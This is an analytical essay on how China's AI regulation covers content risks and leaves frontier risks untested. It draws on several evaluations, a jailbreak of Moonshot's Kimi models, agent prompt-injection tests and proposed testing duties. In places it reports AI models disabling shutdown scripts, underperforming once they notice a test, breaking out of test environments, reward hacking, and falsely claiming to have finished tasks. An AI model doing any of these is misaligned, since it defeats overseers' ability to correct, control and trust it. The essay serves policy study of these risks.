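The large company does three times as much testing as the start-up but publishes less than a third as many tests, so an outsider who counted published tests would think the start-up was more careful.

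Different incentives and resources could explain such a difference. A start-up that gives away its weights needs developers abroad to trust and talk about its models, and a technical report is cheap advertising. If the company has already run a safety test, adding the result takes little work. A large company has a security department and long experience with officials, so it can test more and report privately. It also has more to lose if a journalist finds an embarrassing test result in a technical report.

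Comparing developers by the share of their models with a published safety test can exaggerate the differences between them. A well-funded company that releases twenty versions of a model will have a lower share than a start-up that releases two, even if each publishes one careful test of its flagship.

The evidence for the pattern itself is thin, though. DeepSeek, also a start-up, has the lowest grade of the three Chinese companies in the index. Alibaba did better than DeepSeek on openness, and its disclosures about misaligned behaviour impressed reviewers. Labenz's impression came from private conversations, and people at a large company may be better at telling a visitor what he hopes to hear. The difference between Z.ai and Alibaba may have more to do with who runs them than with their size.

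Private test records could show what developers do before release, and Chinese regulators already hold some of them. Regulators could directly compare the content-safety self-assessments of large companies and start-ups. For risks involving pathogens or loss of control, they would first have to ask the companies what testing they had done.

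## How much of the risk do these reviews cover?

The mandatory reviews in China cover political content thoroughly, other illegal content fairly well, only part of the privacy problem, and almost none of the frontier risks. No rule requires Chinese developers to produce records of tests for pathogen or loss-of-control risks, so regulators probably hold very few. Some developers do more than the rules require, and outside tests suggest that some of this voluntary work has an effect.

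### Six kinds of risk

The first three questions in this table are about the review a developer goes through before launching a public chatbot in China. The last is about how models and companies perform in outside evaluations, whether or not the developer was required to test.

| Risk | Must the developer test before release? | Is there a pass mark? | Do officials check before launch? | Do outside results suggest that it works? |
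|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Yes | Yes, for outputs and refusals | Yes, by using the model | Mostly, in final answers |
| Other illegal content | Yes | Yes, but one score covers all 31 risks | Yes, though politics comes first | Partly; less well when users try to get round the safeguards |
| Privacy | Yes, for answers and training data | Only within the overall scores | Mostly by reading documents | Poorly, judging by later police inspections |
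| Cyberattack | No | No | No | Unevenly; some models refuse openly malicious requests but help with technical tasks |
| Biological and chemical weapons | No | No | No | Poorly; many models answer dangerous questions |
| Loss of control | No | No | No | Unclear; testers have seen deception and broken restrictions |

China's main AI rules cover the service itself, which is where political content, obscenity and privacy breaches mostly do their harm. But a chatbot that helps someone with a pathogen can harm people who never used it. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who studies AI governance in Beijing, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that the rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

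Political control goes well beyond filtering. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes political requirements as increasingly part of how companies design and run AI systems. The group opposes these controls, so it has no reason to make them look good, but it may overstate how completely they work. When CAICT and Ant Group tested the largest version of DeepSeek's R1, presumably without the filters in DeepSeek's own app, 6 percent of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. A review that samples only final answers would miss this problem, because the model writes its reasoning before the final answer, as separate text.

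Other illegal content is easier to get out of a model. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output tripled when testers tried to induce it. CAICT didn't name the model, so the model's customers can't act on the result.

Models are also weak on accuracy, although the national standard covers it. All fifteen models that CAICT tested made things up more than 10 percent of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. A model like that could still pass the official test, because the test averages results across all 31 risks.

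The police found privacy problems with training data at more than 60 percent of the firms they inspected in 2026. Those firms were running registered models, so registration had evidently not prevented the problems.

The gaps in the table also appear outside China. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most better at setting up institutions than at evaluating models or verifying what companies do. In late 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that AI companies generally still lacked independent oversight and measurable limits.

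The World Internet Conference, organised by the CAC, is China's main international event on internet policy. Its report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with limits set in advance, wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax, Tencent and CAICT. People at these companies therefore know what a fuller review would include, even though their regulator doesn't require one.

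### When only one task counts

One worry is that strict content tests make frontier testing worse by taking time away from it. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the general argument in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered an employee who has several tasks and an employer who can measure only some of them. If the employer pays more for the measured tasks, the employee shifts effort to them from the others, even if the employee cares about the others as much as before. For example, a teacher paid according to pupils' test scores will spend more time on test practice and less on creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a flat wage than to reward only what is easy to measure.

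A hypothetical developer has 100 days of testers' time before a launch and divides it between content and weapons. The first days of testing find the most problems, so suppose the benefit grows with the square root of the time spent: four times as many days bring twice the benefit. If the testers spend *x* days on content, the company's total benefit is

*w*√*x* + √(100 − *x*),

where *w* is how much the company values content work compared with weapons work. The company does best when it spends *w*² days on content for each day on weapons.

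| Value of content work (*w*) | Days on content | Days on weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 |

At *w* = 1, managers consider content testing and weapons testing equally worthwhile. Regulators then start blocking launches over bad content, which raises *w* to 3. Weapons testing falls from 50 days to 10, even though nobody at the company has become less worried about weapons.

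The result depends on testers' time being scarce. If the company could hire any number of testers at a constant price, it would do as much weapons testing as it thought worth paying for, however much content work it also had. The argument therefore applies best to start-ups. Z.ai, for instance, has complained of a shortage of staff, while Alibaba could more easily hire a second team.

Chinese developers' public record fits the prediction, since they do the most where the state requires it. But the record would look the same if they had never intended to test for weapons. Showing that content rules displaced other testing would require figures on how testers spent their time before and after the 2023 rules, and no such figures are public. American developers face no comparable content filing, yet several also do badly in tests of unmeasured risks, so neglect can arise without content rules.

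### CAICT's test of coding models

In 2025, CAICT assessed fifteen code-writing models from companies with plenty of experience with content rules. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Z.ai's GLM models and two were DeepSeek's. CAICT had them write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code. It looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as help with malware.

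CAICT rated nine of the models medium risk, three low risk and two high risk, and put the remaining one in its "controllable" category. AI Safety in China gives the main figures:

- People without expert knowledge got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts.
- 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without any changes.
- Against more advanced attempts to get round their safeguards, the models rejected fewer than 40 percent of requests.
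- They resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose.

All fifteen models were open-source, so CAICT presumably tested them without the filters that a company adds to its own app. The results describe what someone could do with a downloaded copy. Alibaba's or DeepSeek's own service might have blocked many of the same requests.

CAICT's results are good evidence that experience with content review doesn't by itself produce strong safeguards against cyber misuse. But the models tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones can write much more dangerous code. The percentages also don't show how serious the attacks were.

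A 58-page report that CAICT published at the same time explains that its officials set priorities by weighing how severe a harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. They gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because they considered it very severe but unlikely in the near term. The report didn't discuss biological, chemical or nuclear risks, which surprised the newsletter's editors because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed them before. CAICT also found that foreign safety tests put more weight on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, a difference that a state testing body has little reason to exaggerate.

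### The American test of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, ran a more detailed test. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, with no extra filters. For the safeguard tests, it used the American models as the public gets them, with their developers' filters on.

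| What CAISI tested | How | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious cyber requests | 30 requests with a clearly stated harmful purpose | Refused most of them |
| Building software that exploits a flaw | 10 tasks of up to 300 steps each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions, scored for willingness and detail | Answered more often than the American models, but less often than other Chinese ones |
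| Hijacking an AI agent | Malicious instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents | No public attack succeeded |

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 against public jailbreaks, and the model resisted them moderately well. Even when a jailbreak produced an answer, the answer often contained less useful detail than the model would otherwise have given.

The two cyber results seem to conflict because the tests used very different requests. Each request in the first test stated a harmful purpose. The second test gave the model a flaw in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and asked it to build the most powerful exploit it could. A security engineer might legitimately ask for the same thing. A model that has learned to refuse requests that sound bad will refuse the first kind and help with the second.

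The harm this help could do depends on the model's ability. On a set of 41 such flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent of the available points, compared with 38.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. CAISI switched off the American services' filters for this comparison to measure ability. A criminal would therefore get more from the best American models if they did not refuse to help. Still, CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability on par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out only four months earlier.

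CAISI's comparison of safeguards is a fair way to judge the danger from a downloaded model, since a criminal who runs GLM-5.2 at home doesn't have to install Z.ai's filters. It is a less fair way to judge how well the companies train their models, because some of the American refusals may have come from filters outside the model. CAISI didn't test Z.ai's own service, which might refuse more requests. But anyone with the weights can also remove the model's trained refusals, so the results understate how easily a determined person could misuse the model.

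The centre belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI, so its findings warrant some caution. But it reported that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models, and it is unlikely to have stressed that if it only wanted to discredit Z.ai.

Z.ai had published coding scores for GLM-5.2 but no results for cyber ability, agent security or safeguards. This fits the multitask argument, although customers, not the CAC, reward good coding scores.

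### Concordia's risk monitor and the American average

CAISI and CAICT each tested models at one point in time, while Concordia AI follows models over time from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the first edition of Concordia's monitor, which covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control in the third quarter of 2025. Concordia gives each model a capability score, a safety score and an overall risk index.

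The highest risk index had risen over the previous year in all four areas, by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biology, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemistry. Models that reason at length before answering were far more capable than other models but hardly any safer. Refusals varied enormously:

- On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of the questions, and 35 percent refused fewer than 20 percent.
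- On a similar set about chemistry, 30 percent of models refused more than 80 percent, and a quarter refused fewer than 40 percent.
- In a test with 31 kinds of jailbreak, 40 percent of models scored above 80 out of 100, and a fifth scored below 60.

These figures cover models from all countries, so they don't measure Chinese safeguards separately. The comparison between closed and open-weight models may also be uneven. Outsiders can usually reach closed models such as GPT and Claude only through their developers' services, which may add filters, while testers can run open-weight models without such filters. Concordia found the two groups about equally safe overall, except in biology, where open-weight models did worse.

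Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 against jailbreaks, and both kept a low risk index in every area. Elon Musk's Grok, also American, showed a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk. The good American average is therefore largely due to two companies that keep their best models closed.

A newer set of tests shows how large this effect can be. The American company Gray Swan launched a tracker in December 2026 that includes 25 scenarios for reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often several models cheated:

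| American model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These five rates average about 25 percent, or about 57 percent without the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The five models are not a representative sample of American models, but they show that a national average can be a poor guide to a particular developer.

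Z.ai's and Moonshot's open-weight models were among the worst for cheating, but so were those from the American company Nvidia. Another open Nvidia model had the highest failure rate, 94.3 percent, when attackers hid malicious instructions in the material it was processing. Some of the apparent difference between countries probably reflects whether models are open or closed, or whether their developers have worked on a problem. Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, says a business that hosts an open model itself needs reasonable behaviour to be built in by default. Such a business doesn't get a hosted service's filters and has only those it adds itself.

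### Moonshot and the Kimi models

The clearest recent example of a private test missing a problem is from July 2026, when the security company Mindgard got two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to ignore their safety limits. The models then gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said a compromised Kimi model would also produce harmful suggestions on other subjects without being asked.

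Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026) reports that, by Mindgard's account, Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked it for comment in September. Mindgard published its findings on 12 September. Moonshot then said it was conducting an internal review, was talking to Mindgard and welcomed outside scrutiny.

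The case is limited evidence of danger. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* points out that the researchers did not establish that the advice would work. A model's advice can sound alarming but fail in a laboratory. Mindgard also sells AI security testing, so it benefits from publicity about insecure models.

It isn't clear how far Moonshot's service filters were involved. Mindgard believed a compromised K2.6 could let hackers run code on infrastructure connected to the model, which suggests Mindgard tested at least that model through a hosted service. If so, the service's protections had failed along with the model's own.

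Moonshot told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal testing. That may well be true. It means Moonshot had tested for weapons to some extent, although no Chinese rule required it. But a refusal rate says little about a persistent user. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 95 percent of the time, which is the national standard's pass mark for questions it must refuse. If each attempt were independent, someone who asked 20 times would get an answer with probability

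1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Real attackers usually do better, because they change their approach after each refusal. Moonshot seems to have measured roughly the same thing as a content review, which is how often the model refuses. That left the company unprepared for people who keep trying.

### Do content skills carry over?

Defenders of the Chinese approach can reasonably reply to the multitask argument that content review could make frontier testing cheaper. A company that prepares for the filing has to write test questions, train its model to refuse some of them, keep records and hire people to judge the answers. It could add questions about pathogens to the same system at little extra cost, so stricter content rules might increase both content review and frontier testing.

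Suppose, in the earlier example, that content rules have raised *w* to 3, but shared staff and software double what each day of weapons testing achieves. The company now spends about 18 days on weapons instead of 10, and those days achieve as much as 36 would have without the shared resources. That is much more than 10 but still less than the original 50. The shared resources would have to make each day about 2.4 times as productive to restore the original level.

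Some evidence supports the reply that refusal skills carry over. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, which the filing does not test. In Concordia's first edition, the risk indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose early and then fell. Concordia AI concluded from its results for the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. This is roughly what we would expect if refusal skills carry over, since a model can prevent much misuse by declining to answer. But Concordia tracks developers worldwide, so the improvement may come more from methods they all share than from Chinese content rules.

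The official procedure probably helps with models that other people download. It also tests models without their filters, so developers have to train good behaviour into the model, and that training stays in the weights when people download them. A filter for forbidden words is separate from the weights, so a company that had only learned to filter would not pass on similar protection.

Expertise is harder to transfer. A content reviewer can tell whether an answer insults a national hero, but it takes a biologist to judge whether an answer would help someone grow a dangerous virus, and a security researcher to judge an exploit. China has such experts, but many work outside the companies that release models. In late 2025, AI Safety in China described a cyberattack benchmark from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It tested seven leading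 models against networks of several machines with real defences, and none got past protections such as web application firewalls. A developer could run this kind of test before a release, although the 2025 results would not show what a model released today can do.

Several developers have recently done more than the simple multitask argument predicts. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot weakened the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 24 October 2026, because it didn't want to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". DeepSeek commissioned an independent evaluation from Concordia AI, published as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia designed and ran the tests, and it agreed its fee in advance so that the payment didn't depend on the results. DeepSeek could not revise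 or veto the findings.

Neither example shows that content rules led to this work. Moonshot made its announcement eight days after the Commerce Ministry proposed banning exports of AI that generates malware, and about a month after the publicity over Mindgard's findings. These events gave its managers new reasons to care about a risk that the filing ignores, so cyber ability had started to count in the multitask argument's sense. Regulatory pressure is a weaker explanation for DeepSeek's decision, because no Chinese rule called for an outside assessment.

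Content-review skills help least with loss of control, because the danger lies in what an AI system does rather than what it says. The Chinese safety company Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek's version 4.1 and found large improvements over earlier versions, close to leading closed models in several areas. But the model sometimes prioritised finishing a task over following restrictions on how to do it, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Mint reports that in controlled experiments, models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek falsely claimed to have completed tasks and tried to get round restrictions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026) notes that some models can tell a test from real use, which can make test results misleading if the models behave differently when tested.

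A reviewer can't find this behaviour by asking questions and reading the answers. The reviewer has to give the model tools and a long task, record every action, and check whether the model did what it reported. Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun's chief scientist, argues that harm can arise at any point while a system carries out a task, so developers also need to monitor their models after release. A company preparing for the filing would have to build most of this testing and monitoring separately.

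## What would make developers test for frontier risks?

No Chinese rule in force requires developers to test for frontier risks before release. Officials have published advice that describes these risks in detail, and they are drafting rules for AI agents that might eventually require some of these tests. Whether a measure changes developers' behaviour depends on whom it binds, what it requires them to test before release, and what happens if they don't comply.

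| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Whom it binds | Frontier tests required before release | If a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Advice | Nobody | None | No direct penalty |
| Emergency response guidelines | Advice | Nobody | None | No direct penalty |
| May 2026 policy on AI agents | Government policy | Officials, who may then write rules for developers | None yet | No penalty yet |
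| Agent safety standard | Being drafted; binding once in force | Providers of agents for the public | Not settled | It could not lawfully offer the agent |
| CAICT's Safety Benchmark 2.0 | Voluntary | Nobody | None | Nothing |
| Industry ministry's benchmark | Being built | Nobody yet | None | Nothing yet |
| Cybercrime law | Draft | AI providers, if enacted | None; providers would watch for malicious code | Depends on the final text |

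### Three editions of advice

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the most complete official list of AI risks in China. TC260 has published an edition every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first edition a "toolbox" rather than a new hard law. That edition sorted risks into flaws in the technology, harm from its use, and wider effects on society. The 2025 edition added more than 30 measures for developers and users, such as being able to restore an earlier version of a model. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that the 2025 edition also introduced principles for grading risks by severity.

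TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), and this version is much more concrete about loss of control. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026) describes reported cases in which models disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse once they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 says such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people may not be able to foresee or control where this leads. Anyone designing a test for loss of control could start from the reported cases.

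But the framework is "not mandatory", Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), though regulators may use it as a benchmark. It also lists so many risks, including foreign export controls that cut off chips, that a company can easily work on risks other than frontier ones. TC260 describes promoting innovation as the "first priority".

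TC260's advice can become something officials enforce, but so far its advice on frontier risks has not. The committee dropped the passage on weapons and self-copying models when it turned its 2024 technical document into the national standard that companies now test against.

The emergency response guidelines, which TC260 issued in September 2025, are also advice. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents, such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines also recommend that providers of generative AI monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically. A company could follow this advice well and still not know whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, because monitoring shows only what users have asked for so far.

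### The rules for agents

Agents have moved up the regulatory agenda much faster than weapons, probably in part because of one product. In early 2026 Chinese companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read email, run programs and act on its own. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March the national cyber emergency team, CNCERT, warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make the agent leak data. The intelligence service followed with a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which had over a million views on one social network, according to AI Safety in China. Regulators also restricted the use of OpenClaw in state-owned companies and government offices.

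China's May 2026 policy on AI agents sets different oversight depending on where they are used, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide which uses are allowed and to apply filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the policy relies on companies' self-assessments, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

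This makes sense for the mistakes an agent might make in its job, since an agent that approves loans can do more damage by misreading an instruction than one that books meeting rooms. But it is a poor way to find dangerous abilities, because those depend on the model rather than on where it is used. A general office assistant might run on the most capable hacking model in the country and still fall into the lightly supervised group.

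The policy also puts less pressure on developers than some reports suggest. Outlook India, drawing on Reuters, describes it as requiring developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. In the translated text, officials mostly call for research and better tools, and say they will "explore" a system for evaluating agents' security, so a developer can't easily violate the policy.

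The mandatory standard could be much stronger. Xinhua reported in July 2026 that the national standards authority had approved a project called "Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications". China Mobile, a state electronics standards institute and CNCERT lead the drafting, and the CAC oversees it. The drafters are supposed to turn broad safety limits into testable requirements, which regulators would use as a legal basis for market access. Under China's Standardization Law, nobody may provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard, so a failed test would keep an agent off the market.

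The standard covers agents offered to the public, so it would probably not apply to a laboratory's internal agents or to uploaded model weights. Xinhua's report lists the main risks as leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intention. Tests for these would cover some of what safety researchers mean by loss of control, because an agent that exceeds its permissions is a small-scale case of what they fear. The report gives no indication that agents would be tested for whether they help with weapons.

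TC260's other work on agents has a similar emphasis. A 90-page report from the committee lists 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, including one on testing. AI Safety in China found that the report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though some of its measures suggest concern about losing human control. In July, standard setters also published draft requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. According to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026), these requirements would extend Chinese rules beyond content moderation and training data.

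The mandatory standard was approved less than six months after the first OpenClaw warning. TC260 had been describing loss of control since 2024 without any comparable result. Work on agent standards began before OpenClaw, so the product didn't cause all of this, but officials seem to have responded more to a visible problem on many people's computers than to a description of a possible one.

Many Chinese experts also doubt that an agent could escape. According to Geopolitechs, they think such scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access and switch it off. They are partly right, since an agent can't copy itself to a machine it can't rent or break into. But a model that is good at hacking can break into more machines, and the cases in the new framework include a disabled shutdown script. A developer therefore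 has to test each model to see whether the limits hold.

### Tests that nobody has to pass

CAICT already has a list of suitable tests. Its Safety Benchmark 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, added a "frontier safety" category covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. This was a large change from 2025, when CAICT published results only on hallucinations and coding models.

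AI Safety in China cautions that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new categories. The first results were for agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful text, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT has usually published its results without naming the models. A developer with a bad score therefore doesn't lose customers or its place on the market, and may decide not to delay the release because of it.

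The industry ministry's newer project looks less promising for frontier risk. In July 2026, one of its research centres invited companies and experts to help build a benchmark. Chen reports that it will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the national standard for content, which suggests that the centre is building a better test of the same things. The benchmark will include stress tests and jailbreak attacks, which would also be useful for frontier risks. But the six areas it will measure, which include fairness and privacy, don't include weapons or loss of control.

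One binding rule applies to developers before they have a product. Measures that the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued in April 2026 require companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees, which review AI projects before they go ahead. Some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. A committee could ask for a test of dangerous abilities, but at this stage there may be no model to test. CAICT and another institute are still planning the standards for what reviewers should look for.

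### Laws in preparation

If passed, the draft cybercrime law would require developers to watch for malicious code that people mass-produce with AI. This duty concerns how people use a service after launch, and a developer can't watch what strangers do with a downloaded copy of its model. The duty might still lead to some testing, since a company that knows what its model can write will find it easier to recognise misuse.

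A comprehensive AI law could go further. The economic planning agency promised faster legislation in November 2026, but that promise leaves the law's contents open. Legal scholars have proposed several versions. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers of foundation models to assess and prevent "systemic and catastrophic crises". A group at Nanjing University prefers a 13-page basic law that leaves details to later rules, which might delay a testing duty by years. According to two articles published in state media in April, conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

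Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two scholars at Tongji University, propose a permanent centre for open-weight models, which the filing largely doesn't cover. The centre would assess the models' risk based on how capable they are and how widely they could spread. The scholars don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they say this could change quickly if capabilities jump. China would then need the centre at short notice, which is a good argument for setting it up early.

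### Adding frontier tests to the filing

Zhang and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for a testing duty. They want the CAC to approve a model only if its developer has passed tests for dangerous abilities and has a frontier safety policy. The core of such a policy is a series of conditional promises. A company might promise not to publish a model's weights if the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

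Zhang and colleagues start from China's Emergency Response Law, which divides emergency work into four phases: reducing risks and making plans, watching for warning signs, responding to the emergency, and rebuilding. The first two take place before a disaster or as it begins. The government can monitor earthquakes with instruments, but it has no comparable way to detect a dangerous AI model in advance. Regular tests for dangerous abilities would provide that warning, and the company's safety policy would specify beforehand how to respond to a bad result. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a fire-resistant building code, as opposed to a fire escape.

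The proposal would need only modest changes to the paperwork. Companies already have to keep documents on training data and monitoring, and their models must pass an assessment for the 31 content risks. The proposal would add a safety policy to the documents and frontier tests to the assessment. At a minimum, the policy would name several levels of ability that the current model has not reached and the extra precautions for each.

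This account is convincing on how the government could act, but weaker on what it wants. Zhang and colleagues infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes, meaning events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, because China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents next to earthquakes and infectious diseases. But the same list includes network data security, where most incidents kill nobody, so an official could read the plan and prepare for a large data leak.

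The proposal would also have the same gaps as the filing. A company could pass the frontier tests with this year's model, then put a far more capable one into the same chatbot next year without filing again. It could publish weights without filing at all. To cover these cases, the CAC would have to require new tests whenever a model became substantially more capable, and require tests before a developer released a model's weights.

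### Yellow lines and red lines

China already has a template for such a policy. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, with detailed limits for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add protections and oversight before continuing. A "red line" marks a risk the developer should not accept, and crossing it can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

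Suppose a company is planning a model with ten times the computing power of its last one. Under the Shanghai framework it would do roughly the following:

1. Before training, it predicts the new model's abilities from scaling laws, which are formulas relating performance to the resources used in training.
2. Before release, it tests the model. For biology, the framework points to WMDP-Bio, a set of questions on hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills.
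3. It compares the results with the yellow and red lines, and adds protections or holds the model back if necessary.
4. After release, it keeps monitoring.

The hardest part is deciding what test score means a model has crossed a red line. One of the biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A high score on a question set shows that a model can produce dangerous facts, but not that it would help someone who lacks laboratory skills. Zhang and colleagues mention human uplift studies, in which researchers compare what people can do with the model and with other tools alone. These studies come closer to showing whether it would, but they are slow and need volunteers and specialists.

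The Shanghai framework may reach developers through TC260 sooner than through a law. In March 2026, the committee set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia has since joined the group. At its first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The priorities that TC260 published four days later include agent safety, guardrails and companion services, but no standard on dangerous abilities.

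### Can Chinese companies afford the tests?

A company that is trying to catch up with American rivals has good reason to fear another delay. How much delay a test adds depends on whether the company is waiting for something else anyway. If frontier tests take *t* weeks, the official review takes *f* weeks and the two run side by side, the tests delay the launch by

max(0, *t* − *f*) weeks.

If the review takes eight weeks, four weeks of frontier tests would not delay a new chatbot, although they would still cost money and take staff time. For a developer that publishes weights within hours of finishing a model, *f* is zero and the tests would add the full four weeks. The objection is therefore strongest for open-weight releases, where a mistake is also hardest to undo.

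The government could reduce the cost by applying the rule only to the most capable models. Start-ups with weaker models would be exempt, and leading companies would need expensive protections only if their models came near a risk threshold. Delaying a model's release can also hurt security teams that would use it for defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful, according to Outlook India. Giving security teams early access, as Z.ai did with its next model, solves much of this problem.

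### Can regulators judge the results?

The CAC's reviewers can recognise forbidden speech, but few are likely to know whether a protocol for growing a virus would work. The regulator could hire people who do. It reportedly already outsources some content testing, and CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia all have experience with frontier tests. Other governments have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for limiting what deployed AI systems can do, or for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

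Hiring experts doesn't solve the problem of models that behave differently when they detect a test. Officials would need to treat a good result as evidence about one version of a model under certain conditions, and ask how hard the testers had tried to bring out its abilities. A fixed pass mark, like the 90 percent one for content, would be easier to administer but much less informative.

### Would the policies become a formality?

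A company could meet the requirement with thresholds, precautions and a signed document, and still release every model it built for years. For example, it might promise strict precautions once a model can design a pandemic virus without human help, but promise nothing for models that help a trained biologist design one. Zhang and colleagues accept that self-auditing can lead to underreporting. They also cite the researcher Jonas Schuett, who argues that the high cost of pausing development gives companies a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

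The state could keep companies from choosing convenient thresholds by setting minimum thresholds itself and having independent testers check models against them. These might become outdated, since officials revise standards more slowly than companies release models. That seems the smaller danger, because a slightly outdated threshold still stops some releases, while one that a company chose for its convenience may stop none.

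Adding frontier tests to the filing would also help with the multitask problem, in which companies neglect whatever regulators don't measure. If a bad result on weapons could block a launch as surely as a bad result on political content, managers would have a reason to give testers time for both. A binding rule would keep careful companies from falling behind careless domestic rivals. It would not protect Chinese companies from foreign competitors, a worry that some American developers cited when they weakened their own promises to pause.

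### Would publication work in China?

California and the European Union rely partly on written plans that others can check. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law allows fines of up to $1 million, and a company also risks embarrassment if a journalist, researcher or employee shows that it broke its own published rules. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice write a safety framework, mainly for the regulator, before putting a model on the market. They can use the code to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The code also calls for public summaries where these would help reduce risks.

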